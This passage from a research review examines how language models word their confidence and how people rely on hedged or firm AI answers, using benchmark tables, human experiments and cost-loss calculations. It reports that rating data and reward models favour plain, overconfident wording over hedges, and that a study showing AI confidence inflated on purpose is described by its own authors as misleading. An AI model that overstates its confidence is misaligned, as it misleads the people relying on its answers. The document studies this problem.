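| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 | 0.25 | Fail |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 | 0.24 | Fail |
| with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 | 0.25 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 | 0.17 | Pass |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 72% | 0.16 | 0.20 | Pass |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 | 0.21 | Pass |

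*Constant forecasts and results: own calculations.*

The new training fixed both links in Qwen3-8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced the most faithful version, but that version's confidence still fails the test. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a less faithful Llama version whose confidence passes. If a developer put the more faithful version's confidence into words, the wording would report that confidence accurately, but the confidence itself would mislead readers.

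The three commercial models have the opposite problem, in that their internal confidence is good enough to be worth conveying but their wording loses much of it. This loss isn't inevitable, since both trained models kept faithfulness scores above 0.8 after their confidence was converted into ordinary hedges. The training used only 2,000 questions about obscure facts, and the improvement carried over to mathematics and science. Liu and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the training would work as well on much larger ones.

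### Failing subjects inside a passing average

Averaging over several subjects makes a confidence signal look better than it is, because a(1 − a) is larger for the mixture than the average of its values for the separate subjects. If a model is right 95% of the time in one subject and 45% in another, a constant forecast scores 0.21 on an equal mixture of the two, but separate constants for each subject average 0.1475. If the model always states 95% in the first subject and 60% in the second, its overall Brier score is 0.159, which is well below 0.21 and so easily passes. In the second subject alone, however, it scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.2475 a constant forecast would score (own calculations).

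For their experiment with people, Poelitz and colleagues used 228 of the 554 puzzle placements, taken from the first two puzzles of each session.

| Placements | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 554 | 53% | 0.648 | 0.253 | 0.249 |
| The 228 in the experiment | 36% | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.232 |
| The other 326 | 65% | – | 0.243 | 0.227 |

*Last row and constant forecasts: own calculations.*

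Overall, the stated belief scores almost as well as the constant forecast. It scores about 0.04 worse in the harder part, where it doesn't distinguish right placements from wrong ones at all, and nearly 0.02 worse in the easier part. Much of the apparent discrimination in the pooled data came from the difference between the two parts, which is useful only to someone who doesn't already know which placements are harder.

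The passes in the previous table need the same caution. GPT-5 passes by about 0.024, a margin that would disappear if its accuracy varied across the ten sets with a standard deviation of 15 points or more. The threshold for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also about 15 points (own calculations). The sets range from school science to deliberately obscure facts, so a spread of that size is quite possible. ConfidenceBench mixes calculations that most models find easy with questions whose answers nobody can know, which probably helps the models tested on it in the same way.

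Models' tone changes much less between subjects than their accuracy does. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) rated how decisive the reasoning was that models write before they answer.

| Subject | QwQ-32B: accuracy, decisiveness | DeepSeek-R1-8B: accuracy, decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics (AIME) | 87%, 0.75 | 63%, 0.83 |
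| Law (LegalBench) | 82%, 0.62 | 76%, 0.67 |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 47%, 0.68 | 40%, 0.74 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 11%, 0.55 | 6%, 0.68 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded slightly more confident on the expert questions, where it was nearly always wrong, than on law, where it was right three times out of four. Readers who judged its answers by the tone of its reasoning would do worst on the questions that most need checking. Reasoning training didn't make the models' wording more faithful, and prompts that had helped other models mostly didn't help these.

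A reader who read QwQ-32B's tone on the expert questions as a probability would be off by 43 percentage points. That error alone adds 0.19 to the Brier score, nearly twice the total score of a constant forecast of 11%, the model's true accuracy on those questions. The tone therefore fails the requirement however well it separates right answers from wrong ones. But a reader relying on a uniform hedge wouldn't know that accuracy had fallen to 11%. If they assumed the model's average accuracy across all subjects tested, 58.5%, they would be off by 47 points (own calculations).

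More generally, if accuracy falls by the same amount at every wording level and both styles again convey the same average confidence, the drop adds the same penalty to both Brier scores, so their ranking doesn't change. Confidence-matched wording loses more than uniform caution when the firmly worded answers lose the most accuracy, as happens when a model mistakes one thing for a similar one.

Language could have this effect, although the evidence is thin. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested only English questions, and they warn that their results may not hold in other languages. Suppose the model in the running example answers in a language in which it is less accurate. Its firm answers are now right 60% of the time instead of 80%, and its hedged ones 50% instead of 55%, but its wording is unchanged. Matching's Brier score rises to 0.32, against 0.27 for a uniform hedge that readers still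 take to mean 70%. The high-stakes reader's loss rises from 1,600 to 2,800 under matching but stays at 1,000 under uniform caution (own calculations). A developer who has confirmed that matching works in English would have to measure the accuracy of the firm answers again in each language before relying on matching there.

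## What people did with well-aimed and badly aimed hedges

Confidence-matched wording helps only if people treat hedged answers differently from firm ones in the right cases. The most detailed evidence comes from the human half of the puzzle study, in which Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to judge moves an AI had already made. Participants read a recorded conversation and took the place of the person giving instructions, who normally couldn't see the AI's board. They rated how likely the AI was to have placed the intended piece and how confident it sounded. Then they chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The AI was right on only about 36% of these moves.

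### The same moves with different hedges

The researchers kept the moves the same and varied what participants saw, with 41 to 43 people in each of five groups. One group read the AI's original messages, which were often vague and sometimes just repeated the instruction. Another also read a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. Two more groups read the descriptions and saw hedges on some moves. In one, the researchers, who knew the right answers, added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, a rule added a hedge whenever the model's stated belief was spread widely enough over the pieces. The last group read the original messages but could see the board.

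| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Average judged chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 78% |
| Description, no hedges | 78.6% | 57.1% | 67% |
| Description, researchers' hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 56% |
| Description, self-triggered hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 62% |
| Original message, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 54% |

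With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description helped considerably, because they could compare the piece with what they had asked for. The AI sounded equally confident with or without the description, at about 86 out of 100.

The researchers' hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right moves fell by 5 points, which was not significant. People who saw these hedges decided about as well as people who could see the board.

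The self-triggered hedges made the AI sound as unsure as the researchers' hedges did, but people who saw the self-triggered ones were much worse at telling right moves from wrong ones, and the difference was significant. Compared with the description alone, the self-triggered hedges did not significantly change how often people accepted right or wrong moves, so the results suggest harm but don't establish it.

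Poor aim explains most of this. Of the 42 moves that the rule hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. Models' ordinary hedges are not aimed much better. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models that weren't asked to hedge did so on 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, an AUROC of 0.56.

### Caught errors, false alarms and missed errors

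Poelitz and colleagues also broke the results down by whether the AI was right and whether its move came with a hedge. The table shows how often people accepted the same moves without hedges (in the description-only group) and with them.

| Type of move | Researchers' hedges: without → with | Self-triggered hedges: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Caught error (wrong, hedged) | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
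| False alarm (right, hedged) | None | 87% → 49% |
| Missed error (wrong, not hedged) | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The researchers' hedges significantly reduced acceptance of the errors they marked. The self-triggered hedges reduced it by 16 points, which was not significant (p = 0.22). The self-triggered hedges had their largest effect on false alarms (correct moves that were hedged), where acceptance fell by 37 points. That figure comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers treat it as descriptive. Across all correct moves, acceptance fell by 18 points, which was not significant (p = 0.09).

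The false alarms show a kind of harm that the cost-loss model leaves out. The model assumes that readers have only the wording to go on, but these participants also had the descriptions. Among the moves that the rule would later hedge, people who saw no hedges accepted right moves 30 points more often than wrong ones. With the hedges, the gap was 8 points (own calculations). The hedges seem to have replaced people's own judgment, which was fairly good.

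The study gives no clear evidence that selective hedging makes unhedged errors look safer. Acceptance of these errors rose from 56% to 62% under the self-triggered hedges, but not significantly. Under the researchers' hedges it fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because accurate warnings made people warier of every move.

People also discounted the hedges heavily. When the researchers hedged wrong moves, the AI's apparent confidence fell by 50 points, from about 86 to 36, but people's estimate of the chance that the move was right fell by only 17 points, from 63% to 46%. A developer who measures only how unsure the AI sounds will therefore overestimate how much the wording changes what people believe.

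### What the trade was worth

With the self-triggered hedges, people accepted about 6.7 fewer right moves and 4.4 fewer wrong ones per 100 moves. Those hedges reduce overall harm only if accepting a wrong move does more than 1.5 times as much damage as needlessly rejecting a right one. With the researchers' hedges, people accepted 1.8 fewer right moves and 13.2 fewer wrong ones, which almost anyone would consider worthwhile (own calculations).

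In the cost-loss model, accepting a wrong move does L − C of damage and rejecting a correct one does C, so the self-triggered hedges help readers whose threshold is above 0.60. The next table applies the acceptance rates to the three readers from the running example and treats every rejection as a check that costs one unit.

| Loss per 100 moves | Low stakes (L = 2) | Medium stakes (L = 4) | High stakes (L = 10) |
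|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 121 | 221 | 519 |
| Description, no hedges | 108 | 180 | 398 |
| Description, researchers' hedges | 96 | 143 | 282 |
| Description, self-triggered hedges | 110 | 174 | 365 |
| Checking every move | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Own calculations.*

Even with the researchers' hedges, the medium-stakes and high-stakes readers would lose more than if they checked every move, because the AI was wrong nearly two thirds of the time and people still accepted more than a third of its errors. A uniform warning that made everyone check everything would have been best for both. However, the study did not test uniform caution, and experiments with blanket warnings give little reason to expect people to obey such a warning so fully.

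The AI's low accuracy also makes the self-triggered hedges look better, because there are fewer right moves to hedge by mistake. If the AI were right 70% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, these hedges would prevent 2 wrong acceptances per 100 moves, but also 13 right ones. They would then reduce overall harm only if a wrong acceptance did more than six times as much damage as a needless rejection (own calculations).

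Participants judged recorded moves, so their choices didn't affect the puzzle, and they never had to deal with a mistake or carry out a check. Many rejections were also mild. In both hedged groups, participants chose to give a more specific instruction on 17% to 19% of moves, compared with 11% with the description alone. In a live conversation, doing so might take a few seconds and produce the right piece, which would make false alarms less harmful than they appear here.

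### Confidence labels that point the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (AAAI 2026), reports an experiment that separates well-aimed hedges from badly aimed ones more clearly. The researchers object that earlier studies of AI confidence typically assume it is well calibrated. They discuss the danger of that assumption in healthcare, but they tested it on logic puzzles, not clinical cases.

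The 184 participants answered each of 20 puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. Each piece of advice came with a label describing the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles the label suited the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was mismatched, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five had the middle label.

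Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with suitable labels and by 2 points after they saw advice with reversed labels. Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but they also differ in discrimination, because the suitable labels perfectly separate right advice from wrong. The 18-point gap is therefore between two extremes, neither of which matches any real system.

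Both types of misplaced label did harm. High confidence in wrong advice made people more likely to give up a right answer of their own, though most still kept it. Low confidence in right advice had a stronger effect, because most people who started with a wrong answer kept it. The experiment probably understates the danger of false confidence. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so few had a right answer to give up.

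The middle label did nearly as well as suitable high and low labels. Fregosi and colleagues measured *appropriate reliance*, roughly the share of cases in which people followed right advice or resisted wrong advice. It was 0.47 with suitable labels, 0.25 with reversed ones and 0.43 with the middle label. If these rates held generally, high and low labels would outperform a constant middle label only when at least 82% of them pointed the right way, and in the experiment 53% did (own calculations). This result only weakly supports uniform caution, because the three sets used different puzzles and participants saw the middle label alongside high and low ones. But it agrees with the break-even analysis, in which wording that distinguishes strongly between answers requires a strong confidence signal.

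Participants also rated advice as more useful when it sounded surer. On a four-point scale, high-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice averaged 1.87, while suitable labels scored only 0.12 points higher than reversed ones. A developer who relied on user ratings would have much more reason to make the model sound confident than to aim its hedges well.

### Plain statements and early overconfidence

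In an earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on openings like "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt. A plain "The answer is" also got nearly 90% reliance, so these participants trusted an unhedged answer about as much as one that claimed certainty.

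The researchers then had new groups play 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In one version, every firm answer was right and every hedged one wrong, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In two other versions, the AI's confidence was misplaced five times, all in the first 20 rounds.

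| Version | Right choices in the early, flawed rounds | Right choices in the later, accurate rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five firm wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges did more harm at first than confident errors, but people recovered from them completely. After a few confident errors, people were still making worse choices even once the AI's wording had become perfectly reliable.

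Participants accepted 73% of the firm wrong answers, which Zhou and colleagues describe as overreliance. But accepting every firm answer was the best strategy available, because about two thirds of the firm answers in those rounds were right and the scoring favored relying on any answer more than 50% likely to be right. The later loss seems to come mainly from participants rejecting firm answers that were right. Participants in this version relied on 9% of hedged answers, which explains only about a third of their errors in the accurate rounds. The rest would mean that they rejected roughly a fifth of the firm answers, all of which were right (own calculation, assuming that the 9% applies to those rounds). A few confident errors can therefore lead people to reject some of a model's later firm answers, even when its confidence is justified.

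Each version started with only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless participants. This may also have removed some who were badly misled.

According to the same paper, the models are reluctant to hedge partly because of the people who rate answers during training. In public collections of such ratings, hedges were slightly more common in the answers that raters rejected (5.0%) than in those they chose (4.5%). A reward model, which learns from ratings like these to score a language model's answers, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Training against such scores would push a model toward the plain wording that people trust most.

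*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), a follow-up study, repeated the reliance test with bilingual speakers. People relied heavily on firm wording in all five languages. The same speakers were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its translation in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers routinely hedge more. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but the extra hedging did little to protect readers.

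The study also supports the concern that firm answers may be less reliable in languages other than English. When the researchers had GPT-4o state how certain it was on multiple-choice questions, 11% of its strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin.

### Wording adjusted to a real model's confidence

The experiments so far mostly used hedges that researchers had scripted. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tied the wording to the confidence of actual models, using GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. Its 301 participants read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

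When people read the models' default explanations, their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own token probabilities separated them better (0.75 to 0.78), so most of the information in the models' confidence did not reach readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. People thought an answer was more likely to be correct with each step up in stated confidence. Longer explanations also made answers more believable, but didn't help people judge whether they were correct. Long explanations of uncertain answers can therefore offset some of the benefit of matching hedges to confidence.

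Steyvers and colleagues then simulated matched wording by keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to suit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. For all three models, people's estimates in this subset were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

This is the best evidence that hedges based on a real confidence signal can improve what readers believe. But no participant used a model with matched wording, so the simulation can't capture how people would respond to hedges that kept proving right. The researchers also chose questions spread fairly evenly over the models' confidence levels. Models answer most everyday questions with high confidence, so hedges would do less there to separate reliable answers from doubtful ones.

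Matching the wording to the AI's confidence improved participants' beliefs about its answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, they agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but, unlike readers in the cost-loss model, had only their own guess to replace it with.

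But giving people a way to check may not be enough. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with answers from a small GPT-4o model that was right on half of them. Participants could search the web and follow links. Some saw the model's uncertainty as a single bar for the whole answer, others as a figure for each step of the reasoning or as shading on individual words. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy over showing no uncertainty.

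Displaying the model's uncertainty changed people's behavior, though not always toward more care. Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often. Figures for each reasoning step made them check outside sources less, as if the numbers were a substitute for checking. The researchers deliberately did not select answers on which the model's uncertainty was accurate, so the results reflect how accurate the uncertainty was as well as how it was shown. The displays used graphics and numbers, and hedges in ordinary sentences may work differently.

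### When exaggerated confidence helps

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This seems to contradict the case for accurate wording.

Participants answered questions with two options, such as which period a painting came from, by moving a pointer along a scale. The midpoint meant complete uncertainty, and each end meant certainty in one option. A marker then showed the AI's advice on the same scale, and participants could revise their answer. This advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

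People were right only 64% to 73% of the time on their own, yet they left their answer unchanged about half the time after seeing the advice. The researchers used data from these interactions to predict how people would respond to different levels of displayed confidence, then searched for the adjustment that would make final answers most accurate. This adjustment moved the marker toward the ends of the scale, so even hesitant advice looked fairly sure.

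In new experiments, this exaggerated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all four tasks. Among British participants, the gain over unadjusted advice was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for recognizing cities. Gains were generally larger on tasks where the AI was more accurate.

Overstating an AI's confidence can help people who undervalue its advice. In a simplified case, suppose someone knows they are 70% likely to be right, but switches to the AI's answer only if the AI seems at least 10 points surer. They would ignore advice that is 75% likely to be right. If the AI's displayed confidence were inflated to 81%, they would switch and be right more often.

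The result holds only if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person gives the AI's advice too little weight, and the developer knows the AI's true accuracy at each level of confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues state the last condition themselves, explaining that nobody can calculate how far to distort the AI's confidence if it is unreliable. They also describe their method as unsuitable for practical use, partly because it misleads people.

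These findings are consistent with the break-even analysis, which is about perceived confidence. If readers take every expression of confidence as weaker than it is, stronger wording brings their perception closer to the truth. But readers in the puzzle study overestimated, judging moves that were right 36% of the time to be 78% likely to be right, and exaggeration would have made that worse. Fregosi and colleagues warn that inflated confidence may help in simple settings but do harm where users can't notice the mismatch.

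### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared uniform caution with confidence-matched wording by giving different people the same answers in the two styles. The closest is a small test in the appendix to Vodrahalli and colleagues' paper, in which 100 people did the painting task with one of four markers. Two of the markers varied with the AI's confidence, one showing it as it was and the other exaggerating it. The other two always sat at the same distance from the midpoint, so they showed which option the AI favored but not how sure it was.

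| Marker | Participants | Accuracy before → after advice | Gain, adjusted for people's first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 25 | 69.0% → 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Exaggerated confidence | 28 | 69.9% → 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Constant, moderate | 23 | 63.2% → 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Constant, high | 24 | 70.3% → 81.5% | 29.1 points |

Both constant markers produced larger gains than calibrated confidence, but this is weak evidence for uniform wording. The AI was right on 90% of the paintings, so people who simply copied it would have beaten all four groups. Varying the confidence mostly gave people reasons to reject advice that was better than their own guess. The same variation could be useful with an AI that is wrong more often, or with people who can look up the answer. The groups were also too small to settle much, and confidence was shown as a marker on a scale, so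 the results may not apply to hedges written in sentences.

The participant judgments that Steyvers and colleagues have published could provide a somewhat better test. The filter they used to simulate matched wording could also simulate uniform caution, by keeping only the answers that began "I am somewhat sure". Comparing the Brier scores of the two subsets would show which style left readers with more accurate beliefs about the same models. The comparison would still be approximate, because participants saw all three openings mixed together.

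## Whether readers learn to correct for a model's tone

Most participants in these experiments used an unfamiliar AI once, but people use the same assistant for months. Over that time they could learn that its firm answers are right 80% of the time, not 95%, and trust them accordingly. This would favor the confidence-matched style, because the miscalibration would no longer mislead readers, and they could still use the wording to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

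### What practice can teach in each style

Once readers know how often answers at each wording level are right, confidence-matched wording gives a better (lower) Brier score than uniform caution, even if readers also know exactly how often the uniformly hedged answers are right. This holds whenever firm and hedged answers differ in accuracy. In the running example, the score is 0.195 for matched wording and 0.21 for uniform caution.

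Readers can also learn how often answers with a constant hedge are right. If they learn from experience that the figure is 70% rather than 45%, low-stakes readers stop making needless checks. But because the hedge is the same on every answer, it can't help them tell which 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

Even partial learning can change the result. In the running example, confidence-matched wording does better on average than a well-understood uniform hedge once readers have corrected 18% of their misreading at both levels. The high-stakes reader has to correct a third of it before firm answers seem less than 90% likely to be right. The low-stakes reader has to correct two thirds before they stop checking hedged answers. A reader whose threshold is just above 80% has to correct nearly all of it (own calculations).

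### Fifty rounds with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well people learn such corrections. Their 200 participants watched one-second animations of colored dots. After each one, an AI named the color with the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage, rounded to the nearest 10. Participants judged whether the AI was right, were told immediately if it was, and earned one cent for each correct judgment. They did this 50 times, in a session that typically took nine minutes. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

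The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, and each participant saw only one.

| Condition | Typical confidence in right answers | Typical confidence in wrong answers | Correct judgments, first ten rounds | Correct judgments, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
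| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

*Typical confidence: own calculations from the published distributions.*

People adapted to overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds, but only 19% in the last ten. They had much more trouble adapting to reversed confidence, where 44% of participants failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

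Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. *Baseline trust* is how far a person trusts the AI whatever number it gives, and *confidence sensitivity* is how much the number changes their mind. The two combine as

log-odds of perceived accuracy = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). After each round, the person compares the outcome with the accuracy they expected and adjusts both quantities in proportion to the surprise. The change in sensitivity also depends on how far the stated confidence was from 50%.

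At the start, people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. Over 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, their baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while their sensitivity to stated confidence rose from about 0.6 to about 2.8. An answer given with 60% confidence seemed about 70% likely to be right at first, but only about a third likely by the end (own calculation). In the reversed condition, successful learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15. The others ended near zero, so they had learned to ignore the stated confidence but not to treat higher confidence as a sign that an answer was less likely to be right.

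By the same formula, readers learn less from practice with uniform caution. If the stated confidence never changes, the right-hand side is a single number, so readers can learn only whether it is too high or too low.

This was an easy signal to learn from, because in the three conditions that weren't reversed, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.998 (own calculation). People had to give the number more weight than they did at first. In the running example, they have to do the opposite. The wording exaggerates a weak signal, so a reader who starts by taking it at face value has to cut their sensitivity to it to about a third of its initial level. Readers can also miss a weak pattern by chance. One firm answer in five is wrong, but after ten firm answers, 38% of readers would have seen at most one error (own calculation). Li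 and Steyvers also used percentages, which are probably easier to keep track of than phrases such as "I think".

### Learning without prompt feedback

Outside the laboratory, people seldom find out immediately whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much this matters. In the third, about 200 students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was confident in.

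| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students persuaded on the fifth question, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students got feedback after every question, they clearly took the assistant's record into account. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time, which wasn't a significant difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the two assistants had persuasion rates of 89% and 90% on questions that students felt unsure about. Those students rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often, but they followed it anyway.

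The 67% figure shows that the assistant's good record made students easier to mislead on the one occasion when it was wrong. Similarly, a reader who has correctly learned that firm answers are usually right has no protection when one is wrong.

Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, and that the outcome may come late, depend on many other causes, or never become clear. Their participants also had to learn only whether to trust the assistant at all. Learning how much to trust firm and hedged answers separately would take more evidence. But the students had no money at stake, and people might pay closer attention to an assistant's record when its mistakes hurt them.

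Readers also learn most about the answers they choose to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and only 14 said they always verified responses. A reader who checks only hedged answers will soon learn that these are right 55% of the time, not 40%, but may still believe that firm answers are right 95% of the time. In the running example, this partial learning would lower the Brier score of confidence-matched wording to 0.2085, slightly better than that of uniform caution. The low-stakes reader's loss would fall from 640 to 600, but the high-stakes reader would still lose 1,600 (own calculations). Readers discover some firm errors without checking, but only after those errors have done damage.

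Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most of the screenshots included an indicator of the answer's reliability, such as a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. The type of indicator had small effects on trust and general impression, but these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, learning that the answer was right raised trust by 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and learning that it was wrong lowered trust by 1.42 points. Confident errors damaged trust more than hedged ones, although this may be because participants trusted confident answers more to begin with.

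These participants seem to have revised their opinion of the chatbot as a whole. Each saw only one answer, so they couldn't have learned how well the indicator predicted accuracy, which takes several answers at each level of confidence. In interviews for the same study, people also disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and some as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, a belief that gives readers a reason to skip the checks that would correct it.

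Immediate feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants saw whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. They left their estimate unchanged 67% of the time. People who never changed it were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task, while the others' error fell from about 30 points to 21. Some participants may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it, so the study probably overstates how often people learned nothing.

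### When the model or the subject changes

A reader's correction for tone helps only while the same wording signals the same accuracy, and developers adjust both models and their tone several times a year. Suppose the high-stakes reader has learned that firm answers are right 80% of the time and now checks all 600 of them. If an update raises their accuracy to 95%, the reader still spends 600 on checks, when acting without checking would lose only 300 (own calculation). The reader should eventually stop checking so much, because each check may reveal the improvement. A fall in accuracy is more dangerous for a reader who has stopped checking, because that reader is less likely to notice it.

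The effects of inaccurate confidence may take a while to fade. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a betting game, a few answers with inaccurate confidence damaged both trust and performance, which recovered very slowly.

Changing the subject within a conversation causes the same problem. Models' accuracy varies much more between subjects than their tone does, so a reader who has learned how much to trust firm wording on law would have to learn this again for obscure science, and may not realize they need to.

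A developer could tell readers that the model is miscalibrated, but this may lower their trust whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that helping people recognize miscalibration reduced their trust in an overconfident AI, which was the right correction. But it reduced their trust in an underconfident AI by nearly as much, when they should have trusted that AI's answers more than its stated confidence suggested.

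### The same phrase from a confident and a doubtful model

Readers also adjust to a model's usual tone without knowing anything about its accuracy. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a geography quiz with two AI agents. As in *Relying on the Unreliable*, they saw only how each answer began. Each agent began 20 answers with moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's". One agent began its remaining ten answers with expressions of certainty, and the other with expressions of doubt.

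Participants relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points less often when they came from the agent that usually sounded certain. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was about 20%. That phrase sounds doubtful next to "I'm certain" but fairly sure next to "It could be".

In the confidence-matched style, readers don't attach a fixed level of confidence to any phrase. If a developer adds a more confident phrase at the top of the scale, readers may start to doubt the "I think" answers more, even though the model is no less confident in them. Developers therefore have to measure perceived confidence using the mix of phrases readers will see, and repeat the measurement whenever that mix changes.

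A uniformly cautious model gives readers no such contrast among its own answers. Readers may compare its hedging with the tone of other assistants, or they may come to hear the hedging as its normal tone, in which case they would gradually perceive its answers as more confident. Zhou and colleagues didn't test constant hedging, so this is only a plausible extension of their findings. They did find that participants rated the doubtful agent less competent than the certain one (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5) and that fewer wanted to work with it again (40% against 74%).

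### False alarms and the best warning threshold

A hedge on a right answer is a kind of false alarm, and people may stop responding to warnings that are usually unnecessary. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this reaction to the cost-loss model. They estimated that it costs the villagers in the fable $60 to run to the boy's aid and $600 to lose three sheep. By the standard rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even if up to 90% of his cries are false alarms, but the villagers in the story stopped responding long before that.

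Let q be the share of warnings that people act on, c the cost-loss ratio C/L, and h the probability above which the forecaster issues a warning. If all forecast probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common and reliable, the expected loss, as a fraction of L, is

1/2 + qc(1 − h) − q(1 − h²)/2.

If q is fixed, this is smallest when h equals c, which is the standard rule. But a lower threshold produces more false alarms, and these may reduce q. Roulston and Smith first try the simplest assumption, q = h. The best threshold is then

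h = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] ÷ 3,

which is about 0.58 when acting costs very little. For the villagers, with c = 0.1, it is 0.59. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.59 would cut their expected loss from 0.46L to 0.33L, because they would respond to 59% of the cries instead of 10% (own calculations). The boy would stay silent about many real wolves, but the villagers would have ignored most of those warnings anyway.

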